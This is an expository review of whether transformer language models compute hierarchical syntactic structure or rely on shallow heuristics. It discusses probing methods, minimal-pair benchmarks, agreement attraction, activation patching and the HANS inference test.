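# Do transformers compute hierarchical syntactic structure or rely on shallow heuristics?

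## Sentence structure and how a transformer reads a sentence

In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the closer noun, "cabinet", is singular. A language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next word, will usually rate "are" above "is" here. Virtually all modern language models are transformers, neural networks that receive the sentence as a flat string. Researchers disagree about whether a transformer predicts "are" by working out which words group together, by using cues that happen to give the same answer, or by some of each.

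Linguists draw the grouping as a tree. The sentence splits into "the keys to the cabinet" and "are on the table". The left part splits into "the keys" and "to the cabinet", and "to the cabinet" splits into "to" and "the cabinet". Each of these groups is a constituent, a set of words that acts as one unit. For example, "they" can replace the whole of "the keys to the cabinet", but no single word can replace the adjacent words "cabinet are". The constituent that the verb agrees with is its subject, and the noun that determines the subject's number ("keys") is the subject's head. The order of the words doesn't always determine the tree. In *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*, Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues (2011) give the example "The boy saw the man with binoculars", whose meaning depends on whether "with binoculars" groups with "the man" or with "saw".

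A hierarchical rule refers to phrases and how they nest, such as "the verb agrees with the head of its subject". A linear rule refers only to word order, such as "the verb agrees with the nearest noun". After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb agrees with "keys" under the hierarchical rule and with "cabinet" under the linear one. A noun like "cabinet", which comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) credits the term to Bock and Miller (1991).

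So "are" looks like evidence for the hierarchical rule. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because "agree with the first noun" is also a linear rule and it also picks "keys". The correct answer eliminates one wrong rule and leaves another standing. To separate them one needs other sentences, and Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, have a useful pair: "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy". The next verb agrees with "toys" after the first string and with "boy" after the second (as in "the toys that the boy likes"). The nearest-noun rule fails on one, the first-noun rule on the other, and the hierarchical rule gets both. (Even here, "take the first noun, unless 'that' has turned up, then take the latest one" would survive. There is always some longer recipe, and the most an experimenter can do is make the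 surviving recipes implausible.)

Such recipes are shortcuts, or shallow heuristics. They rely on cues such as position, word identity or plausibility, which often give the right answer without the sentence's structure. A shortcut need not involve position. In "The dogs that chase the cat bark", a model can choose the verb without a syntactic tree if "dogs bark" appeared often enough in its training text.

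Shortcuts work well on most ordinary text. Linzen and colleagues took about 1.35 million sentence beginnings from Wikipedia, cut off just before a present-tense verb, and used some of them to train an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It erred on 0.83% of the test cases. A version that saw only the common nouns, in order, still erred on just 4.2%. But when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, differing in number from the subject, the noun-only version erred 46.4% of the time and the full network at most 6.5%. An average score on ordinary sentences is therefore very weak evidence of which rule a network uses, and nearly all the useful evidence comes from the small set of sentences where shortcuts tend to fail.

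### Where the question comes from

Linguists debated these two kinds of rule long before anyone tested neural networks on them. As Millière (2024) recounts in *Language Models as Models of Language*, Noam Chomsky held that human language use involves unconscious rules that operate on hierarchical structures, and that children acquire these rules with the help of an innate language faculty. Part of that claim is structure dependence, the principle that rules of grammar apply to phrases and clauses rather than to sequences of words. The standard example is the yes/no question. "The man is tall" becomes "Is the man tall?", and a child who heard only such pairs might conclude that the rule is to move the leftmost "is" to the front. Applied to "The man who is tall is in the other room", that rule yields the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is in the other room?" The English rule moves the verb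 of the main clause, and finding that clause requires knowing the sentence's structure.

Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested whether children ever try the leftmost-verb rule. Thirty children aged three to five put questions to a Jabba the Hutt doll, on prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". Of their 168 questions, 40% were ungrammatical, but none contained the error that the leftmost-verb rule predicts. In 39 of the 67 ungrammatical questions, the child put an extra "is" in front, as in "Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?" These errors leave some doubt about the result, because on their face they do not show which "is" the child had copied, and Crain and Nakayama ran a second experiment to investigate them. They also noticed a version of the first-noun problem in their own test. A rule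 that moves the *rightmost* verb also turns "The man who is tall is in the other room" into a grammatical question, so they added a sentence with the relative clause at the end to exclude that rule.

Researchers still dispute what these facts show about human learning. Berwick and colleagues take facts like these as support for an innate, language-specific constraint, while Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014), in *Child language acquisition*, argue that innate universal grammar does not help explain how children learn language, including structure dependence. For research on transformers, the design of the test is more useful. The learner's experience fits two rules, and new sentences show which rule the learner has adopted. Researchers have since trained transformers on this same question-formation task.

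### What a transformer does with a sentence

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each. The rest of the computation changes these vectors. Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, ignores word order by itself, so designers supply position information, either by adding a position-dependent pattern to each vector or by making the comparison between two tokens depend on how far apart they are. In models that cannot look ahead, that restriction also provides some information about order. The model can therefore easily use notions like "first" and "nearest" from the start, but it has to learn relations such as "subject of".

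The vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest version of the well-known model GPT-2 and many more in current systems. Each layer contains several attention heads. In a model that reads from left to right, a head working at position $k$ computes a weight $a_{kj}$ for every token $j$ up to and including $k$. The weights are never negative and sum to one, and the head returns the weighted average

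$$\sum_{j \le k} a_{kj}\, v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a transformed copy of token $j$'s vector from the layer below. The weights come from comparing a "query" vector computed at position $k$ with a "key" vector computed at position $j$: the better the match, the larger the weight. At the word "cabinet", where the model has to predict the verb, a head could put nearly all its weight on "keys" and bring over the information that "keys" is plural. Whether that counts as syntax depends on *how* the match came about. The query might match a mark that earlier layers left on subjects, or it might match the first noun in the string.

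An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block follows the heads and works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, often thousands per layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries in the position's vector, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed pattern to the vector, scaled by the result. For example, a neuron could become active wherever a plural subject has appeared but its verb has not.

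Attention heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to a token's vector, and later layers work from the running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Researchers can therefore remove or replace one head's contribution without changing the others, except those in later layers that respond to the change. The architecture contains no syntax tree and no component for building one.

Training doesn't supply trees either. In next-word training, the model assigns probabilities to the token that follows a stretch of text, and an optimization procedure adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In masked-word training, used for Google's BERT, the model predicts hidden words from the context on both sides. The difference matters for reading the literature because much of it is about BERT, while the large models now in use are mostly trained on next-word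 prediction. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformer language models and found that BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results. BERT can also use the words after a missing verb, which may help it predict the verb's form.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

"Transformers represent syntax" can mean at least three things: that a researcher can decode the structure from the model's vectors, that the model's output depends on that structure, or that the model *computes* the structure by combining smaller constituents into larger ones. In the last case, the model would combine "to" with "the cabinet", then "the keys" with "to the cabinet". Structure can be decodable without affecting the output, because a vector may carry information that no later layer uses. A model could also use structural information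 without combining constituents. For example, it could keep a running count of open clauses from words like "that" and "who" and never represent "the keys to the cabinet" as a unit.

The usual evidence for decodability comes from probes. A researcher runs many sentences through the model, collects the vectors at some layer, and trains a small separate model, the probe, to use them to predict a property of each sentence, such as a word's part of speech or the entire parse tree. If the probe succeeds on sentences it wasn't trained on, the vectors contain the information in some form. The main confound, according to *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), is that the probe may learn the task instead of reading the answer off the vectors. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) points out that under some conditions probes beat chance even when the target is linguistically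 meaningless noise. Even a sound probe gives only a correlation, and Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that this doesn't show whether the model uses the property in its predictions.

There is a pattern in the review by Graichen and colleagues that should make one cautious here. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, with no substantial differences between one grammatical phenomenon and another. Yet the models' actual performance differs clearly between phenomena. If probes measured the structure that models put to work, one would expect the two to rise and fall together. (Publication bias may also inflate the 85%, as the review grants.)

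Behavioral tests examine only the probabilities a model outputs. The experimenter gives the model a beginning such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is", or compares the probabilities of two whole sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". The method doesn't require training an extra learner, which could confound the result. It gives indirect evidence that output depends on structure. If a model follows the hierarchical rule on sentences where every plausible linear rule fails, then something inside it must serve the same function as the structure. The strength of this conclusion depends on which linear rules the test sentences exclude.

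Causal interventions test whether a model's output depends on an internal activation by changing that activation and measuring the effect. The simplest kind, ablation, sets a head's or neuron's contribution to zero, or to its average over many inputs, to see what the model can no longer do. Amnesic probing instead erases a property, such as part of speech, from the vectors and checks whether the predictions change. Ablation is imprecise, because a network can fail just from being in a state that never occurred in training. Activation patching is more precise. Researchers run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", copy one activation from the singular run into the plural run, and measure how far the probabilities shift from "are" towards "is". Repeating this across heads, neurons and positions shows which of them carry the subject's number. It doesn't show how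 the model found the subject, because a model that used the first noun would get the number from the same word, so interventions need well-chosen sentences as much as behavioral tests do.

Another kind of intervention uses a probe to edit the syntactic structure represented in the model's vectors. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) uses the text "I shot the elephant wearing my pajamas. Who wore the pajamas?" The experimenter adjusts the vectors until the probe's output attaches "wearing my pajamas" to "I" instead of "the elephant". If the model uses the information the probe detects, its answer should change too. The result depends on the model. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) recounts a finding that such edits affected the outputs of BERT after its original training, but not those of a BERT trained further on question answering. Graichen and colleagues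 count only 19% of the studies as intervening on the model at all.

The last claim, composition, is the hardest to test. A probe can show that the vectors encode a tree, and an intervention can show that the output depends on it, but neither result shows how the model built the tree. To support composition, researchers would want to show that representations of small constituents form before those of the larger constituents that contain them, and that intervening on the smaller ones changes the larger ones. Behavior can also provide evidence, particularly with center-embedding (a clause in the middle of another clause, as in "The cat that the dog chased meowed"). A model that combines constituents should be able to handle sentences nested more deeply than those in its training text, up to any limit imposed by its number of layers.

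## The case that transformers compute hierarchical structure

The case starts with next-word prediction. To choose between "is" and "are", a model needs the number of the subject's head noun, and in English any number of words can separate that noun from the verb. No model could memorize every such stretch of words, because most long sentences occur only once, but a rule that uses hierarchical structure to find the head noun covers all of them. Training rewards whatever improves prediction, so a network trained on enough text should come to compute something like this rule.

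In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) grant that models sometimes use shallow heuristics, but argue that models are "not purely relying on heuristics or memorization or cheap tricks" and have learned a meaningful part of real linguistic structure. Part of their argument rests on the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins proposed to explain why artificial vision networks came to resemble the visual cortex. The principle is that the more constraints a solution has to satisfy, the fewer solutions there are. Sorting a list, for example, is easy, and programmers have invented scores of ways to do it, whereas a system that learns language has to store words, cope with new contexts and work fast. Futrell and Mahowald therefore expect brains and transformers to share some of their solution.

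That argument is suggestive at best. A transformer can attend directly to any earlier word, so it may be less constrained than a human listener. Even if both use the same solution, that solution may not involve the trees that linguists draw.

The experimental evidence is stronger. Futrell and Mahowald recount that in 2015, Everaert and other generative linguists still claimed that statistical approaches could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone built in the right formal structures. Neural language models have since been shown to be sensitive to this kind of dependency between a question word and the gap it fills, and also to agreement and to clauses inside clauses.

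### Testing models on minimal pairs

Checking whether a model gives grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones is a poor test of grammatical knowledge, because probability also depends on how common the words are. GPT-2 assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about $2^{-55}$, which is 64 times lower, because the grammatical sentence uses rarer words. Asking the model directly is no better, since models with only next-word training seem unable to judge grammaticality explicitly, even though their probabilities reflect it (Lupyan, 2025, *Large language models have learned to use language*). Young children can't make such judgments either, though they use language well.

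Researchers test models' knowledge of grammar with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the detail that makes one of them ungrammatical. The best-known collection, BLiMP (Warstadt et al., 2020), contains 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs generated from templates. For a model that reads from left to right, the experimenter adds up the log-probabilities of the successive words in each sentence. For a model like BERT, the experimenter hides each word in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the hidden words. The score is the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence has the higher total, so guessing would score 50%.

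SyntaxGym, another collection from 2020, has more elaborate designs, which can vary the subject and the verb independently. Futrell and Mahowald use its data to show how GPT-2 handles sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are". GPT-2 always rated the correct verb higher than the wrong one after plural subjects, and did so in 79% of cases after singular subjects. (People who have to supply the verb in such sentences get it right about 85% of the time.) When the verb was held fixed and the subject changed, "is" was always more probable after the singular subject than after the plural one, and "are" was more probable after the plural subject in 95% of cases. So even where GPT-2 preferred the wrong verb after a singular subject, that subject still made "is" more probable than a plural subject did, though not by enough to overtake "are".

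An n-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, has to span five words to connect "keys" with "are" here, and an experimenter can always add enough words between them to exceed a longer model's span. BLiMP controls for this less carefully. Futrell and Mahowald concede that a simple n-gram model does fairly well on some of its sets, though not as well as a neural network.

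The 2026 review by Graichen and colleagues gives the broadest view of how transformers perform. They collected BLiMP results from 25 papers, and all but 8 of 368 scores for particular kinds of contrast beat the baseline. In 7 of 11 kinds, the best transformer matched or exceeded human accuracy. The models that did well on one kind also tended to do well on the others, which the review takes as a sign of general syntactic ability. (It is a weak sign, since a larger model trained on more text would presumably be better at shortcuts too.)

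Transformers do best on agreement, with median scores above 85% in every agreement category. The medians fall below 75% for most contrasts in which syntax interacts with meaning. For example, the word "ever" needs a negative word in the right structural position. "No student who met the teachers has ever complained" is fine and "The student who met no teachers has ever complained" is not, even though "no" comes before "ever" in both. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* that such contrasts still require hierarchical structure, so a defender of hierarchy can't dismiss the low scores as a problem of meaning alone. But the medians pool models of very different sizes, and larger models trained on more data generally score higher.

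Results from outside benchmarks are more mixed. Graichen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 1,557 accuracy scores covering 113 languages. Accuracy on agreement was again above average. It was below average on tests they class under "hierarchical structure", but that category mixes very different tasks, and they suspect that the mixture causes some of the difference. Accuracy also rose by about 7 percentage points with each step on a five-level scale of how much digital material exists for a language, so how well transformers learn syntax depends on the text they learn from.

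### Reading a tree from the vectors

Most researchers who look for the tree itself inside a model use dependency trees, which link words directly instead of grouping them into constituents. In "Dogs often bark", both "dogs" and "often" depend on "bark". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "dogs" is one link from "bark" and two from "often". In the sentence's word order, however, "dogs" is next to "often" and two places from "bark".

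In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, a method for recovering these distances from a network's vectors. The probe is a single matrix $B$. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of two words at some layer, the probe's distance between them is

$$d_B(i,j) = \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2,$$

the squared length of their difference after multiplication by $B$. The experimenter takes a set $D$ of sentences whose trees linguists have annotated and adjusts $B$ to bring this number close to the tree distance $d_T(i,j)$. As Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, write it, the procedure minimizes

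$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{S \in D}\frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j}\bigl|\,d_T(i,j) - d_B(i,j)\,\bigr|,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of words in sentence $S$. The transformer's own weights stay fixed.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's vectors had only three entries, and that "dogs" were $(1,0,3)$, "often" $(0,1,4)$ and "bark" $(0,0,6)$. The third entry grows along the sentence, like a rough record of position. Let $B$ keep the first two entries and drop the third:

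$$B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference between the vectors for "dogs" and "often" is $(1,-1,-1)$. Multiplying by $B$ gives $(1,-1)$, whose squared length is 2. The other pairs work the same way.

| Pair | Places apart | Squared distance before $B$ | Squared distance after $B$ | Links in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, often | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| often, bark | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
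| dogs, bark | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

To get a tree, the experimenter joins all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance. Before applying $B$, this gives dogs–often and often–bark, which just follows the word order. After applying it, this gives dogs–bark and often–bark, the correct tree. The probe's usual score is the share of annotated links it recovers this way.

Squaring the distances lets them match the number of links between words in any tree. In the example, the two links are at right angles, so the squared distance between the ends of the path equals the number of links in it (by Pythagoras, $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$). Ordinary distances can't match every tree. If a verb had three dependents, no arrangement of points could put each dependent one unit from the verb and two units from the other dependents.

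The method is persuasive because $B$ can do so little. The same matrix is used for every sentence, and it transforms each word's vector independently of the others. It can't use the words in between or compute a parse, so whatever distinguishes "dogs often bark" from some other three-word structure must already be in the vectors. Graichen and colleagues found that probing studies most often report the best performance in a transformer's middle layers, after the network has had some opportunity to combine information from different words.

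A structural probe recovers only which words are linked, so it gives the same tree for "Dogs chase cats" and "Cats chase dogs", where each noun links to the verb. In 2024 Diego-Simón and others extended it into the polar probe, which also uses the angle of the line between two transformed vectors. The distance between the vectors indicates whether a link exists, and the angle indicates the type of link, such as "subject of" or "object of", and which word depends on which. If this works, the vectors contain something much closer to the syntactic analysis a linguist would write.

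### What else the probes may detect

In 2019 Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check whether a probe has merely learned its task. The experimenter gives each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. If the probe succeeds, it is flexible enough to learn almost anything, so its success on syntax is weak evidence that the model represents syntax. Agarwal and colleagues report that linear probes do well on this check, recovering linguistic properties much better than arbitrary ones.

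That still leaves open which properties the probes recover. A probe could find many correct links without a parse by joining words that tend to go together, like "dogs" and "bark", or by linking "the" to a nearby noun. To test for the influence of word meaning, Maudslay and Cotterell replaced real words with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", and left the grammar intact. Diego-Simón and colleagues report that the probes failed to generalize to these sentences, but in their own tests with real words, how predictable each word was for the language model hardly affected the probes' accuracy. The two findings are compatible. "Colorless" and "ideas" are both common in a model's training data, even if they never appear together, while an invented word is split into unfamiliar fragments, and the model itself may fail to identify its part of speech.

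Distance between words is a bigger problem. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large and tested them on 80,000 controlled sentences. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where adverbs separate the subject from the verb, a separation of three words reduced accuracy on the subject–verb link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In ordinary text, the probes also did no better than the raw vectors on the most deeply nested links.

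The probes even fail on the report's first example. Given a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tends to attach the verb to both nouns, and it gets more of these parses wrong than right. It does worse when the nouns agree in number ("The mouse by the cat moves") than when they differ ("The mouse by the cats moves"). Language models show the opposite pattern when they choose a verb, giving the correct form a higher probability when the nouns agree in number.

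Some of this may come from the probes. Most links in their training sentences join neighboring words, which biases $B$ towards short distances. If the model encodes trees in a form that no linear map can recover, a linear probe will also distort them. The tree may also be incomplete in the model itself, and these tests can't distinguish that possibility from the others. But the probes do measure more than word distance. Overall, they recover syntactic links far better than a baseline that uses only distance in the sentence, and better than the untransformed vectors.

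### Decoded trees and grammatical behavior

If transformers use the tree that a probe recovers to choose verbs, models with clearer trees should do better on grammatical tests. Agarwal and colleagues tested this prediction in 32 transformers of up to 8 billion parameters. Their result carries particular weight because one of the researchers, Manning, co-invented the structural probe, and because the paper starts from the position that language models have a robust mastery of syntax.

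They trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each model, applied them to BLiMP's grammatical sentences, and found that the share of correct links did not predict the model's BLiMP score. The structural probe explained about 5% of the variation between models, which could easily be due to chance, and less than 1% on subject–verb agreement. The only significant relationship was for words like "themselves" that have to agree with an earlier noun. Even that may be a fluke, since a control probe trained to recover similarities in word meaning, not syntax, also predicted the scores on one kind of contrast, the irregular forms of words.

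Comparing models could miss a real connection, because if all 32 encoded the trees well enough, the differences in their scores would have to come from something else. So Agarwal and colleagues also compared individual sentences within each model. They picked four difficult sets of pairs and asked whether the probe found the link that mattered, such as the one from subject to verb, in the same sentences where the model preferred the grammatical version. In three of the sets, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, about as often as two unrelated coin flips would. This result is more damaging than the comparison between models, but its weakness is the probe, which Diego-Simón and colleagues showed makes many errors on exactly these long links.

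Graichen and colleagues counted 140 papers that examined models' internal components or followed their development in training, and 79% of those claimed clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. But the papers used more than 80 methods, and when the reviewers sorted them by method and phenomenon, the groups were too small and too varied to compare. The reviewers conclude that researchers still understand little about how syntactic representations support the rest of a model's computation. Studies of agreement and filler-gap circuits examine this question one construction at a time.

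### Structure that dependency trees leave out

The probes' failures might also reflect a poor choice of target. Dependency trees are a practical annotation scheme, and transformers might represent something closer to what theoretical linguists propose. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tested this with triples of questions:

- What did she see him eat?
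- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In all three questions, the lower subject ("him" or "he") is one dependency link from its verb, so a probe that recovered only dependency distance should give the same result for each. But in all 13 models that Chen and Chin tested, the measured distance was larger in the "expect" question than in the "see" question, and smaller in the "think" question. The differences were modest, around 5% to 20% of the baseline distance. The extra word "to" could explain the larger distance but not the smaller one, since the subject and verb are adjacent in both "him eat" and "he ate".

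Chen and Chin propose an explanation from minimalism, Chomsky's later theory of grammar, in which the grammar assembles a sentence in chunks called phases. On their analysis, a phase boundary separates "him" from "eat" in the "expect" question and pushes them apart. The same boundary exists in "he ate", but a larger phase there encloses both words and pulls them together. Phase theory doesn't cover distances between vectors, so the account fits only if Chen and Chin also assume that words in the same phase lie closer together and that the pull outweighs the push. They present it as one possible account.

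A simpler explanation is that "he" and "ate" are close because they are a subject and a tensed verb in matching forms. To rule this out, Chen and Chin used activation patching. They ran a model on the "expect" question but replaced the vector at "expect" with the one from "think", without changing any words. They predicted that this would shrink the distance between "him" and "eat" and increase the distance between "what" and "him", and that patching in the other direction would do the reverse. All four predictions held in 8 of the 13 models, but in several of the others at least one change went the opposite way. So the main verb's vector affects how the model represents the clause after it. It is less clear whether this effect requires phases, because the vector at "think" could simply encode that a tensed clause is likely to come next. Chen and Chin leave open whether any of this affects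 the words a model predicts.

Models can also be tested for hierarchical structure without annotated trees. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, compared sentences such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" with versions that replace "and" with "that", which turns a flat sequence of clauses into a nested one. The sentences they tested had four clauses each. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the vectors at the last word, meaning the number of independent ways in which those vectors vary from sentence to sentence. In all six models, the dimensions were similar in the early layers, but from roughly the middle layers on they were higher for the nested sentences. The method trains no probe, so the result can't be due to a probe learning the task. But the nested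 sentences were also harder for the models to predict, and a difference between two kinds of sentence doesn't show that the models compute a tree for each sentence.

The behavioral evidence holds up best. Transformers get a wide range of grammatical contrasts right, including many that short n-gram models get wrong. The probing results support a narrower claim than Hewitt and Manning's method first suggested. A transformer's vectors contain information about syntactic links that word distance alone doesn't explain, but probes recover it reliably only for words that are close together. Evidence that models *use* this information is mixed, since edits guided by probes have changed the output of some models and not others. Murty, Andreas and colleagues used tree projections to study a separate question, whether models build the tree out of smaller phrases.

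## The case for shortcuts, and the view that models use both

The argument from next-word prediction also supports the shortcut view. Training rewards a correct prediction however the model arrived at it. If a simple cue gives the right verb form in nearly every sentence, the rare sentences where it fails add very little to the training signal, and a model that already uses the cue gains little from also learning the structure. Simple cues work very well for English verbs, as Linzen and colleagues showed with their noun-only network.

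Even word order often adds little. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) tested this on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Scrambling the input lowered the scores on nearly every task, but when the researchers first had a language model guess the most likely order, the loss was small or absent. Anyone given the words "ate", "bone", "dog", "the" and "the" can guess what happened. (The language model presumably needs a good deal of grammar to put them in order, so this is a finding about English sentences more than about models.)

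On sentences where a cheap cue and the structure give different answers, models do make errors that the cue predicts.

### Verbs that agree with the wrong noun

People sometimes say "The key to the cabinets were rusty", and they read "were" faster there than in "The key to the cabinet were rusty". Psychologists call this agreement attraction. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) notes that both people and language models generally make more errors when there are more attractors, which are nouns like "cabinets" that differ in number from the subject.

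Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed these errors through training. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size and copies saved at many points during training. At first the models almost always rated "is" above "are", whatever the subject, because "is" is the more frequent word. Within a few hundred training steps they began to match the verb to the noun just before it. Accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects followed by another plural noun, and fell sharply for singular subjects followed by a plural noun. After that, accuracy improved in every condition until the end of training. Most of these changes were not visible in the average score, which rose slowly and smoothly.

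So the models relied first on a lexical shortcut and then on a positional one, both learned in pretraining. The models split some singular verbs, such as "admires", into two tokens, so predicting the second token from the preceding noun requires looking back two tokens instead of one. The same phases generally came later for those verbs, which supports this reading. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models learn the frequencies of single tokens first, then pairs, then triples, but they leave open whether the models strictly follow such counts or just get better at using longer contexts.

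What is left of the shortcut in a fully trained model? Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested eleven models of up to 4 billion parameters, none of them trained further after next-word prediction. They measured surprisal, $-\log_2 P(\text{word} \mid \text{context})$, which goes up by one bit each time the word's probability halves. Subtracting the correct verb's surprisal from the wrong verb's gives the correct verb's advantage. Their regression estimates imply these averages:

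| Beginning of the sentence | Advantage of the correct verb | Times more probable |
|---|---|---|
| The slogan on the poster unsurprisingly … | 7.2 bits | about 150 |
| The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly … | 5.0 bits | about 30 |
| The slogans on the posters unsurprisingly … | 5.6 bits | about 50 |
| The slogans on the poster unsurprisingly … | 5.3 bits | about 40 |

The attractor matters, and since "unsurprisingly" separates it from the verb, the frequency of word pairs like "posters were" can't be the whole reason. But it matters much less than the subject. Changing the second noun's number shifts the balance between "was" and "were" by 2.3 bits after "slogan" and by about 0.3 bits after "slogans", while changing the subject's number shifts it by 10 to 13 bits. (These are averages over sentences and models, so the attractor may still win in some individual sentences.)

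In all four sentences the subject is also the first noun, so a model could do this well with the first-noun rule. Von der Malsburg and Padó's second experiment makes that unlikely. In sentences like "The marines who the officer wants to promote", the verb "wants" agrees with the second noun, and the wrong verb was still 5.3 bits more surprising on average. The first-noun rule fails on these sentences, and although the nearest-noun rule works on them, it fails on the slogans.

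The errors in the second experiment are harder to explain. Most of the models gave the incorrect "want" a higher probability when the other noun was "marines" than when it was "marine", and people also find "want" less surprising after the plural. A nearest-noun rule can't explain this, because "marines" is further from the verb than the subject is. When the subject was plural, ten of the eleven models gave the correct "want" a higher probability if the other noun was singular, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the models sometimes took the number from the wrong noun. No model reproduced the human pattern across these sentences, and results also differed between models. Defenders of the shortcut view can cite the interference, but they would have to say which shortcut produces it.

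Von der Malsburg and Padó also suggest that models may show attraction because their training text contains people's attraction errors. If so, a model that gives "were" some probability after "The slogan on the posters" is accurately predicting what people write, including their errors.

### Word overlap and inference

The best-known evidence for shortcuts comes from natural language inference, where a model has to decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Researchers usually took a pretrained model such as BERT and fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on labeled examples, most often from a dataset called MNLI. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models did well on MNLI by checking whether the hypothesis reused the premise's words. They built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems)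 around three heuristics:

| Heuristic | What a model using it assumes | Example where it fails | BERT where it works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise implies any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The premise implies any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
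| Constituent | The premise implies every complete constituent in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs. For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a model could not use plausibility to find the answer, and used only verbs that appear in the needed constructions at least 50 times in MNLI. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test, but on the HANS pairs where the heuristics fail it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was applying something like them quite consistently.

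Lexical overlap is a lexical shortcut, while the subsequence heuristic is mainly positional. The constituent heuristic is odder, because a model can't apply it as stated without first finding the constituents. A wrong inference can thus rest on a correct parse. (BERT's errors don't show that it had one, since every constituent is also an unbroken string of the premise's words, and the cruder heuristics lead to the same mistakes.)

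McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the fine-tuning data. Among MNLI's roughly 393,000 training pairs, 2,158 support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model can get them right with another shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever that pattern appears. BERT also scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", although it had done well on earlier tests of subject–verb agreement, which requires at least telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT most likely had this information, but that MNLI did not show how it bears on inference.

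They then added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, and BERT's scores rose to about 100% on all six parts of the test. To check whether it had just memorized the templates, they also withheld some of them from training. BERT got every subject–object swap right without having trained on any. It got 0% on the withheld passives, apparently because the passives left in the training data all had the opposite label and it had learned a new shortcut, which was to give every passive that label.

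The most telling result may come from SPINN, an older model that received a parse tree with each sentence and combined the words in the order the tree gives. It scored 2%, 6% and 11% on examples where the three heuristics give the wrong answer. The model had the syntactic structure in its input, but fine-tuning on MNLI did too little to make it use that structure.

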